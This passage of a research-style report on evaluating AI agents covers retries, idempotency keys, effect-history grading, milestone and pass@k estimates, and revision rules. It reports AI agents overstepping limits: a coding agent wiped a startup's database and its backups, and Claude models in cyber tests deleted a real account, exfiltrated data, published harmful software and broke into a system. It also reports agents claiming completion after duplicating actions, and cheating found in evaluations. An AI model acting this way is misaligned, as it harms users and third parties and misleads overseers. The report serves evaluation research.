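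Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests if the agent doesn't know how long a request can take and the service can't recognise a repeat. Suppose an agent always completes the task within ten minutes when the original request is lost. It must then send the request again within those ten minutes. If the original request instead takes 20 minutes to arrive, the agent sees exactly the same things in the first ten minutes, so it sends the request again and the customer pays twice.

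Waiting helps when the delay is short and predictable. When every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds, having the software wait two minutes before checking raised success to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, success reached only 84% even with an hour's wait, and the average task took about 50 simulated minutes.

Agents' duplicate rate was lowest, at 13%, when they had no way to check the current state. It was 28% when they could look it up and 31% when the lookup lagged behind. Without a lookup, strong models asked a simulated human operator in 87% of episodes. When they had a lookup, they tended to rely on it even when it couldn't show a request that was still on its way. The operator always knew the answer and replied within 15 minutes, so asking for help may work less well in practice.

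A fault can also occur partway through a multi-part change. UndoBench tested this on four workflows with the commercial models.

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault midway | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check before retrying | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

*Share of runs that recovered, among those that succeeded without the fault.*

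Detecting a half-finished change helps only if the agent can also repair it. When a fault occurred midway, checking helped on only one workflow, where the agent found that a new version of an online service was already in place and went on to direct users to it. On another workflow, the interrupted operation had left a lock file that blocked every further attempt.

### How idempotency keys help and where they fail

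An idempotency key is a label that the client sends with a request. If the same label arrives again, the server returns the original result instead of acting a second time. The agent can then retry safely without knowing what happened to its first request.

Keys prevent most duplicates when every service accepts them. On LIMBO, offering a key for every action that isn't safe to repeat reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, with no change to the models or their instructions. When UndoBench added keys to all 12 workflows, the commercial models recovered in 97.2% of cases and produced no duplicates in 960 trials. Most of the remaining failures came from invalid model responses before the agent had done anything.

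Keys help only if the server honours them. In UndoBench's main study, the harness attached a key to every request that changed something, but only three of the 12 workflows used a service that honoured it. Recovery rose by about 11 points on average, which was not statistically significant. In the two payment workflows whose services honoured keys, it rose from 40% in one and 65% in the other to 100% in both.

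The agent also has to send the same key with the first request and every retry. On LIMBO, 432 retries of a delayed request reused the original key, and none produced a duplicate. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt sent without a key, and 68% of them produced a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, and the action happened twice both times.

Misleading labels can make some models choose the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid key for a request. When they described the invalid key as an "Alternative key string", Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When they called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna did so in only 10, used the invalid key in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose the valid key. All three models ran with reasoning switched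 off, so the result may not apply to Luna with reasoning on.

Servers may keep keys only for a certain period, after which a retry counts as a new request even if its key is correct. A harness that generates keys can also block an action the user wants. UndoBench's harness calculates each key from the task and the contents of the request, so two identical requests within a task get the same key. If a customer intended to order the same thing twice, the server would ignore the second order.

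### What a final-state grader misses

Suppose a customer owes $50. An agent charges the card, sees a timeout, charges it again, then notices the mistake and refunds one payment. A final-state grader, which checks only the final result, passes the run because the invoice is paid and the customer has paid a net $50. An effect-history grader checks a log of everything that took effect and fails the run because the log shows two charges where the task called for one. The second charge may have overdrawn the customer's account before the refund arrived.

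Suppose the agent handles 100 such invoices. It charges once in 60 cases, charges twice and refunds the extra payment in 25, and charges twice without a refund in 15. The pass rate depends on what the grader checks.

| What the grader checks | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The invoice is marked as paid | 100% |
| The invoice is paid and the customer is $50 poorer | 85% |
| The log contains exactly one $50 charge | 60% |

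The agent's own report cannot replace the log. On LIMBO, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes in which they had duplicated something. In 80%, they also listed no actions with uncertain outcomes.

Even with a complete log, a grader can mistake a lucky guess for a sound decision. Suppose the agent's request times out and a lookup finds no result. The request may have failed, it may still be running, or it may have finished without showing up yet. A retry without a valid key works only if the request failed, and creates a duplicate otherwise. RetryBench therefore replays each decision under all three possibilities and separately marks whether the agent had good grounds for it. With the misleading label, Luna retried 11 times with the invalid key, and a grader that tested only the case where the request had failed would have marked all 11 retries correct.

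Saved logs can also help researchers correct a faulty grader. UndoBench's exactly-once score was initially 0% for every method because the software left a field empty. The researchers recalculated it from the logs without running the agents again.

### Lasting damage in real systems

Researchers usually build and test agents in separate episodes, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Always-On Agents*. The agent receives a task, acts, and then resets. If it deletes an account in a simulated company, the account can be restored for the next run. This kind of test can miss the lasting effects of errors seen in real incidents.

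In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane gives a first-hand account of the deletion described in the first section. The company's customers run their car rental businesses on its software. The OECD records a 30-hour outage. The data was eventually recovered, but customers could not get back the hours they had lost.

According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The live data and its backups were on the same storage volume, so a single command could erase both, and the system didn't ask for confirmation. Access credentials with broad permissions also let the agent reach beyond its test environment. Testing the agent in a sealed copy of that environment would have shown whether it issued reckless commands, but not what those commands could reach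 or how long recovery would take.

In other cases, models caused damage during the evaluation itself. In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. One model deleted a real user's account and downloaded other users' data. Another published harmful software. The hosting site removed it within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it.

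Anthropic could restart its exercises, but that did not restore the deleted account or make the copied data private again. A score for completing the exercise would not have included any of this harm. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In that test, the evaluators had deliberately connected the model to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

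Some of the Anthropic incidents also involved a model that couldn't give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command to quit didn't work, and neither did seven later attempts. The model then broke into someone else's system. In another incident, the software running the test had shut down the target. When Anthropic replayed that run with permission to stop if the environment had failed, the model stopped every time within four turns of finding its target gone. An evaluation that offers no way to stop may therefore record harmful persistence that a working exit would have prevented.

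### Why incidents don't show how often damage happens

Anthropic's counts come from an unusually thorough search, but they still don't give a meaningful rate. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, six of which had entered real systems, or about one in 23,500. The review missed a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million.

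The two rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, mainly because the wider search included many transcripts that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which the model was connected to the internet and could not reach its assigned target. Even a rate calculated that way would not apply to ordinary use, because these models were instructed to attack a target and ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released models.

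Estimating a rate from the PocketOS case is even harder, because nobody has counted how many similar jobs coding agents finished without harm, and founders have little reason to write about jobs that left their databases intact.

A single incident also shows little about how a model usually behaves. In July, Anthropic cited its newest model's decision to stop when it realised its target was real as a reason for cautious optimism. Anthropic later replayed the run repeatedly from that moment, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The original decision to stop may therefore have been luck, although the model might have stopped later in more of the replays.

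Researchers can measure how often a model acts harmfully by recreating an incident in a simulation and running it many times. When Anthropic did this, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30% of the time. But the two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using these rates to predict how they would behave in a real system.

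## How rules on attempts and recovery change dangerous-capability estimates

Anthropic could measure harmful behaviour by replaying an incident because the behaviour appeared in at least 30% of the replays. Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, mount a cyberattack, often look for much rarer events. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) describes how developers could unintentionally give models skills in deception, cyber offence or weapons design. If a model with such a skill succeeds once in 400 attempts, a determined user may eventually succeed by retrying, but an evaluator who runs the task 100 times has a 78% chance of seeing only failures. At 95% confidence, 100 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 3%.

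Even very rare failures can matter when many people use a model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the example of a one-in-a-billion failure, which could still occur many times if more than a billion users ran agents continuously.

### Multiplying success rates over milestones

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate success rates too low to observe directly. One, the milestone method, divides a task into subtasks that the agent must complete in order. The evaluator starts the agent at each subtask as if it had already completed the earlier ones, measures how often it succeeds, and multiplies the rates.

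If a task has two milestones, each with a 5% success rate, the overall success rate is one in 400. With 100 runs at each milestone, the chance that either milestone shows no successes is only about 1%. The standard error of the overall estimate is about a third of what 100 complete runs would give. The total work is similar if each milestone takes half the work of a complete run.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks involving programming, calculation and logic puzzles. They used GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 for each task, with 100 complete runs and another 100 runs at each milestone. They graded the complete runs both by ordered grading, which required the agent to submit the right answer at every milestone in order, and by outcome-only grading, which counted only the final answer.

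| Task | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Complete runs, ordered grading | Complete runs, outcome only | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debug a script | 36.4% (45.2%) | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% (23.2%) | 20% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Number sequence | 66.6% (75.3%) | 72% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 31.7% (39.8%) | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
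| Scavenger hunt through files | 39.2% (47.7%) | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales data | 76.9% (84.4%) | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 24.8% (32.8%) | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Gas volumes | 55.6% (64.9%) | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

*The upper limit is the top of the milestone estimate's 97.5% interval. The expert method is explained below.*

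Under ordered grading, the measured success rate fell inside the interval on nine of the ten tasks. Under outcome-only grading, it fell above the interval on seven, meaning the milestone estimate was too low each time. Two of those seven results, on the marathon and number-sequence tasks, are marginal because the measured rate was less than two points above the upper limit, and a rate based on 100 runs has a standard error of about four points. The results on the scavenger hunt and gas volumes tasks are much clearer, at more than 25 points above the limit.

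Most of these tasks were also far too easy to need the method. Only the program-modifying task had a success rate below 20%. The milestone estimate for that task was 0.1%, but three of 100 complete runs reached the right final answer. A thirtyfold underestimate would be serious in a dangerous-capability evaluation, but one task is little evidence of how well the method estimates rare successes in general.

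### Other routes and repaired mistakes

Højmark and colleagues attribute the underestimates to solutions that don't follow the milestones. For example, a programmer can often fix the faults in a large program in several orders, but a fixed list of milestones covers only one. In the scavenger hunt, a third of the runs reached the right final answer without submitting every earlier answer correctly and in order.

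Recovery could produce the same kind of gap. Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent passes each 50% of the time, so multiplying the three rates gives an estimated success rate of 12.5%. In a complete run, the agent may notice a failed milestone later and go back to it. If it repairs half of its failures this way, it passes each milestone 75% of the time and completes the task about 42% of the time.

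This is only an illustration. Højmark and colleagues don't report how often their agents repaired a failed milestone, so recovery may explain much of the gap or almost none of it. Researchers could help settle this by counting, in the logs, the successful runs in which the agent gave a wrong milestone answer and later corrected it.

The milestone method can also overestimate an agent's capability. Phuong and colleagues started the agent from solutions written by people, which may be cleaner than the agent's own work. An agent that has to build on its own mistakes may do worse from the same milestone. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by starting each run from one of the agent's own successful attempts at the previous milestone.

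### The reweighting error in expert selection

When an agent can't pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues have an expert help it. At each step the agent generates several possible actions, and software ranks them by how probable the model considers them. The expert takes the first one that seems to make progress. If it is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

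1 / (i(i + 1)).

The first action on the list therefore multiplies the estimate by 1/2, the second by 1/6 and the third by 1/12.

The expert method halves an agent's estimated success rate at every step, even when the agent needs no help. In the repeated-doubling task, the agent had to submit a number and keep doubling it. It succeeded in 96% of complete runs, but the expert method estimated a success rate of only 0.4%, which is (1/2)^8.

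This idea relies on importance sampling, in which a researcher makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. The correct adjustment factor is the probability that the agent would take the action unaided, divided by the probability that it takes the action when the expert chooses. If almost every proposed action makes progress, that ratio should be close to 1. This error is separate from the milestone method's problem and would remain even on a task with only one route and no chance of recovery.

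Rescaling the expert estimates can't correct their underestimation of success rates. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding enough trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", lowers its expert estimate to that of a hard task, while the true success rates stay far apart. They also left failed expert runs out of the average, which raises the estimates, but the estimate for every task was still below the success rate under outcome-only grading.

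One suggestion is that evaluators borrow better methods from the study of rare events in physics and engineering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses one such method, multilevel splitting, which approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. But the paper's version works on a model's internal activations, and evaluators would still have to adapt it to agents that act over many steps.

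### What a failed attempt erases

The milestone method estimates the success rate of one complete run, but an attacker may make many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the risk then depends heavily on what a failure erases. Suppose a task has k milestones, each with a small success probability p, and the attacker can make B attempts, where one attempt means one try at one milestone. The chance of completing the task is about

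B × p^k if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, and

(B × p)^k / k! if the attacker keeps every milestone already passed.

A model that must pass four milestones, with a 10% chance of success on each attempt and 20 attempts in total, has a 0.15% chance of completing the task if each failure erases all progress and a 13% chance if failures erase none.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to one of Phuong and colleagues' results. In a task that involved implementing a research paper, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues put the chance of success in one complete run below one in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same results to calculate how many attempts a user could make with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task was still at most 1%. The limit was at least 169 attempts if failures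 erase all progress, but only 10 if the user keeps it.

The same 40 failures are therefore fairly reassuring if a user has to start over after each attempt, but much less so if the user can save a working state and return to it. Users who run an agent on their own machine can usually do this.

Both figures assume that nothing earlier in the attack raises the agent's chance of passing the next milestone above the measured rate. This assumption would fail if the agent learned from its failures, or if a single cause affected every step. Suppose a model can do a whole two-milestone task with one in ten wordings of the request, and fails at both milestones with the other nine. Testing each milestone with a fresh wording each time would give a 10% success rate at each. Multiplying those rates gives an estimate of 1% for the whole task, but the true rate is 10%.

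### Counting one success or requiring all

If an agent completes a task with probability p, then for k independent attempts

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and a 0.03% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because customer service needs an agent that succeeds consistently.

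Evaluators have to estimate both figures from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With two successes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed 20% straight into the first formula would give 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

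Pass@5 (the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds) and pass^5 (the chance that all five succeed) have to be calculated for each task before averaging over tasks. A model that succeeds 20% of the time on every task has a pass@5 of 67%. A model that always completes a fifth of the tasks and never completes the rest also averages 20%, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 20%.

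Current models fall between these extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.6% in all 20 runs (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of single attempts and completed 46.9% of the tasks in all 20 runs. If its chance of success had been 58.3% on every task, it would have completed only about 0.002% of them in all 20 runs, so most of its successes must come from tasks it almost always completes.

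The choice of measure can also affect how dangerous a model looks. The *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report describes a test of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could do machine-learning research. The model's average performance was below the human baseline, but in two cases its best run beat the best solution written by a human expert. The best run matters more than the average to someone who can compare several runs and keep the best one.

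### When an attacker can keep trying

An attacker's situation resembles pass@k when failed attempts use few resources, nobody notices them, and the attacker can tell when one has worked. Removing any of these conditions can greatly lower the chance of success. The table again uses five attempts, each with a 20% chance of success.

| Situation | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing stops the attacker, who recognises a success | 67% |
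| The target locks the attacker out after three failures | 49% |
| Each failure has a 50% chance of exposing the attacker, which ends the attack | 33% |
| The attacker can use only one of the five results and can't tell which ones work | 20% |

Detection limits an attacker's chance of success even when attempts are unlimited. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure ends the attack with probability d, the chance of ever succeeding is p / (p + (1 − p)d). In the third row, unlimited attempts would raise the chance of success by less than half a percentage point.

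Evaluators need evidence that limits on attempts exist before relying on them. *AdaptAuth* (2025) cites an older survey of 150 websites in which 126 still allowed a login after 100 failed attempts.

The cost of repeated attempts also affects who could use a dangerous capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran agents on cybersecurity tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per run. The expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. At $10 per attempt, a success would cost $50 on average if the success rate were 20%, and $10,000 if it were one in 1,000. A cost of $10,000 might deter a casual user, but probably not a well-funded group.

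Pass@k isn't an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. It assumes independent attempts, so someone who learns from each failure may do better. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that pass@k puts no limit on performance after further training.

Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds also magnifies grading errors. If a model gets undeserved credit in 2% of its attempts, it has a 33% chance of at least one false success in 20 attempts. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

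### Predicting many attempts from a few

The standard estimate of pass@k needs at least k runs of each task, which takes a lot of compute when k is in the thousands. Evaluators who extrapolate from fewer runs have to guess how hard the unsolved tasks are. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks ten times each, always completes ten of them and never completes the other 90. If those 90 are impossible for it, pass@1,000 is 10%. If its success rate on each of them is one in 1,000, pass@1,000 is 67%, and there is a 41% chance that all 900 runs on those tasks would fail.

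Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the common practice of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of k and pass@k. The points all come from the same runs, so their errors are related, and a trend at small k may not continue at large k. Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how success rates vary across tasks and use most of their runs on the hardest ones. Their predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 actual attempts per problem. Their method still assumes that success rates follow a particular family of curves, which a few failures on a very hard task can't confirm.

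### How scores rise with the budget

An agent with a larger token budget can work longer, check more of its work and recover from more mistakes. For about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks, AISI saw a success only after raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

Such results look like a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that this can make progress seem to take less compute than it does, because each equal gain takes a constant multiple of the compute needed for the last.

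AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the difference as a change in the 80% horizon, which METR also used for long tasks. For the strongest models on narrow cybersecurity tasks, the horizon rose from about two hours of human work with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper among models released over the previous year.

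As with reasoning traces, a tight token limit reduces measured capability most on the longest tasks. AISI also tested models on a simulated network exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and none completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. That number seems to depend on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that all six models they tested on medical questions had levelled off within 16,000 tokens, while all ten models in AISI's cybersecurity data were still improving at 50 million.

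### Separating revision from extra computation

A larger budget lets an agent think for longer and revise more often, so either could explain a higher score. McFadyen and colleagues provide the best evidence for separating the two effects. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI large budgets on five benchmarks and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. A run counted as successful if any submission was right. In one condition, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In the other, it reported whether the answer was right and ended the run after a success.

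| Benchmark | Gain from a larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, no verdict | Gain from resubmitting, with verdict | One long run → ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 11.7 (1M → 10M tokens) | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% → 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 (64K → 5M) | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% → 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 0.3 (16K → 10M) | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% → 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 (16M → 30M) | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% → 70.1% |
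| TerminalBench | 1.3 (7.3M → 10M) | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% → 72.0% |

*Gains are in points, averaged over models. The budget column compares the upper end of typical published limits with the limit in this study. The ten short runs share the long run's token limit, and one success is enough. The HealthBench figures for resubmission and short runs count an answer as right if it scores above a set threshold.*

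These gains overlap and can't be added together, because a model with more tokens can also submit more answers.

The verdict made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where it raised the gain from 9.3 to 25.2 points. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, so models could not improve by eliminating options. But the verdict also kept the models searching for longer. The share of runs that ended because the model kept submitting the same answer was 98% without the verdict and 46% with it. Part of the extra gain may therefore come from more computation rather than better use of the feedback.

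The scoring rule also gives credit to a model that finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the runs without a verdict, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The gains without a verdict are therefore closer to pass@k, which assumes that someone can pick out the right answer, than to the benefit for a user who accepts the model's last answer.

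The exception was SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, where McFadyen and colleagues report no loss from the stricter scoring. This can be true only when the last submission is scored, because scoring only the first would remove the 12.7 points gained by resubmitting. Models seem to have improved their code and kept the improvements. They could also run the code between submissions, so they had external feedback for their revisions even without being told whether a submission was correct.

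Comparing one long run with ten short ones should show whether it helps more to continue or to start again. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs did 19 points better, which suggests that fresh guesses helped more than further work on old ones. However, the two options had the same token limit but may not have used the same number of tokens. Most unsuccessful long runs on this benchmark stopped early because the model repeated itself, so the ten short runs may have used more tokens in total.

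Newer models tended to gain less from restarting. On FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run than with ten short ones. That could mean they revise more effectively within a run, but the comparison covers only 12 problems.

The cybersecurity results matter most for estimates of danger but provide the least evidence about revision. McFadyen and colleagues took them from earlier AISI work, including a study of multi-step attacks by Folkerts and colleagues. In those runs the software always told the agent when it had succeeded, so there are no runs without that signal to compare against. The results show that a larger budget helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from recovering from mistakes.

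The way evaluators measure the effect of a budget can also distort the result. In a July 2026 note, METR distinguishes between scoring one long run at several points and giving separate runs different budgets. The two methods agree only if the agent behaves the same way whatever budget it expects. An agent that expects 50 million tokens may explore widely at first and score poorly at 2.5 million, while one that knows it has only 2.5 million may immediately try the most likely solution. Scores from the long run would then understate what the agent can do with the small budget and overstate the gain from a larger one. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

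## Choosing and reporting the revision rule in an evaluation

The right revision rule depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude from the score. It therefore makes sense to write that conclusion down first, then allow the revision and backtracking that would be possible in the situation it describes.

### Matching the rule to the claim

| Claim | What to permit | If the rule is too strict | If the rule is too loose |
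|---|---|---|---|
| A determined misuser could achieve this | Every retry, saved state and check the misuser could afford | The model looks safer than it is | The model looks more dangerous than it is |
| The deployed agent does this without causing harm | Only what the deployed software and its users will provide | A usable agent looks unreliable | The score hides damage |
| The model does this better than people | The same opportunities for both | People look better by comparison | The model looks better by comparison |

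In evaluations of misuse, the hardest choice is usually what feedback to give the model. Someone writing attack code can run it and see whether it works, so a test can fairly give the model the same information. Someone following advice about a laboratory procedure may need weeks to find out that a step was wrong, so telling the model immediately would give it help that a misuser wouldn't have. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, as with running code or formal proofs. If nobody knows how many attempts a misuser could make, the evaluator can report results for several numbers instead of guessing one.

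A deployed agent's retries can increase the damage as well as the success rate. Suppose an agent that repairs faulty servers succeeds in 40% of attempts, takes the server offline in 5% and fails harmlessly in the other 55%. If the software retries after each harmless failure, the agent eventually succeeds in 89% of cases (0.40/0.45) and takes the server offline in the other 11%. Retrying more than doubles both rates. A test environment that restored the server after every outage and let the agent continue would eventually record a success in every case.

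The revision rule should also depend on whether a person will check the work. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on benchmarks, notes that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. If a person will review each result, the test can include that person's feedback, but the cost should then include their time.

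A developer may need to make two of these claims about the same model. One score can't support both, but the evaluator can use the same tasks for both claims by running them under both revision rules.

### A paired design on the same tasks

To measure what a revision rule adds, an evaluator can apply several rules to the same first answers.

1. Get a first answer to every task, using a prompt that doesn't mention revision.
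2. Save the answer and the conversation. For an agent, save a copy of its environment too.
3. Continue from a separate copy under each revision rule.
4. Mark the first and final answers, and sort each pair into the four outcomes.

| Condition | What happens after the first answer | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| First answer only | Nothing | The starting point |
| Optional revision | The model may change its answer or leave it, with no hint that it is wrong | Compared with the first answer, the value of review that the model controls |
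| Prompted revision | The model has to reconsider every answer | Compared with optional revision, the effect of the request |
| Revision with feedback | The model also gets the information a real user would have | Compared with prompted revision, the effect of the feedback |
| Undo or reset (agents only) | The agent can also restore its environment | Compared with feedback alone, the effect of restoring |
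| Independent attempts | The model starts afresh, with the same total computation | Compared with any form of revision, whether revising beats starting again |

Starting from saved answers removes a source of noise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's output can vary even at temperature zero, a setting that removes deliberate randomness from word choice. If the evaluator generated new first answers for each condition, some would differ for reasons unrelated to revision.

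Any message the model receives after submitting an answer should be the same whether the answer was right or wrong, so that it doesn't reveal which. McFadyen and colleagues included a condition in which the model got no verdict, but was invited after every submission to refine its answer or try a different approach. Their results therefore describe prompted revision, and a model that was free to stop might have done better or worse.

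In a separate set of runs, evaluators should tell the model the revision rule from the start, in case knowing it changes the first answers. In its July 2026 note, METR recommends that evaluators ideally tell both agents and people their budget and how they will be scored.

A small pilot can help evaluators decide how many revisions to permit. McFadyen and colleagues found that models made 90% of their eventual gain within three submissions on FrontierMath and on HealthBench's medical questions, but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, where models work through a command line, they needed five submissions when they received a verdict and 14 when they did not. A limit of three submissions would therefore suit some benchmarks but cut off much of the gain on others.

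The evaluator should also choose the wording of the revision prompt using different questions from those used for the reported result. Otherwise, the chosen wording may have scored best only by chance. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark for such tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. With 500 questions, that would leave 100 to 150 for measuring an effect that may be only a few points.

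### Spending the same computation on fresh attempts

Evaluators can separate the effect of revision from the effect of extra computation by using a control in which the model spends the same amount of computation on independent attempts. If a single answer takes 2,000 tokens, and answering, critiquing and revising takes 6,000 in total, the model in the control produces three independent answers.

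Matching the model's actual usage is better than setting equal limits, since a model may stop well before its limit. The usage count should include text the model rereads, which can be substantial when each revision feeds the whole conversation back in. METR would also include costs outside the model, such as the cost of running an experiment.

The evaluator must then choose among the three answers in a way the user could. A user with a good set of tests can keep any answer that passes. A user who can't check the answers might take the most common one. If the evaluator counted the control as right whenever any of its three answers was right, the control would benefit from an answer key that the revising model lacked. A second language model might also choose the answer. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, this appeared to recover much of the accuracy lost by scoring only a model's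 first or last submission, at least on some benchmarks.

Whether continuing a run or starting again scores higher also depends on the token budget. When McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench. On the software engineering tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, they did not overtake it until somewhere between 23 million and 30 million tokens, because a short run needs enough tokens to make progress. On those tasks, a control at 10 million tokens would have favoured continuing, while one at 30 million would have favoured starting again. The most relevant budget is the one that a user, or someone misusing the model, would have.

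For an agent, every fresh attempt needs a clean copy of the environment. The control can therefore help show where a gain came from, but not what the agent could achieve for a user with only one live system.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 500 questions and gets 350 right. Revision corrects 40 of its wrong answers but makes 22 of its right answers wrong, so it finishes with 368 right, and its accuracy rises from 70.0% to 73.6%.

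The uncertainty in that gain comes almost entirely from the 62 answers that switched between right and wrong. With b repaired answers, c damaged answers and n questions, an approximate 95% interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Here √(62 − 0.648) is 7.83. Dividing by 500 gives a standard error of 1.57 points, so the interval is about 0.5 to 6.7 points. If repair and damage were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 22, in either direction, would occur about 3% of the time.

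The width of the interval depends on pairing the results by question. If the evaluator treated 70.0% and 73.6% as scores on two unrelated sets of 500 questions, the interval would run from −2.0 to 9.2 points, and the gain would look as if it could easily be due to chance.

The net figure hides the 22 right answers that the model lost. Very different amounts of damage can produce the same gain.

| Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain | 95% interval | Damage rate |
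|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 3.6 points | 2.0 to 5.2 | 0% |
| 40 | 22 | 3.6 points | 0.5 to 6.7 | 6.3% |
| 100 | 82 | 3.6 points | −1.7 to 8.9 | 23.4% |

Accuracy rises from 70.0% to 73.6% in every row. If these were customers' questions, the middle row would mean that revision replaced a right answer with a wrong one for 22 customers. Revision could do more harm than good if those 22 questions were about medicine doses and the 40 corrected ones were about opening hours.

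Some of the 62 switches might also have happened without any real revision, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly on any attempt, answering them again from scratch would change about 25 answers from wrong to right and about 25 from right to wrong. The independent attempts in the control show how much switching of this kind to expect.

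Even 500 questions is a fairly small sample for an effect this size. If the true gain were 3.6 points and answers switched at the same rate, an evaluator using 500 questions would find a significant gain about 63% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 740 questions. If the evaluator had set aside three-quarters of the 500 questions for tuning and found the same gain on the other 125, the interval would run from −2.5 to 9.7 points.

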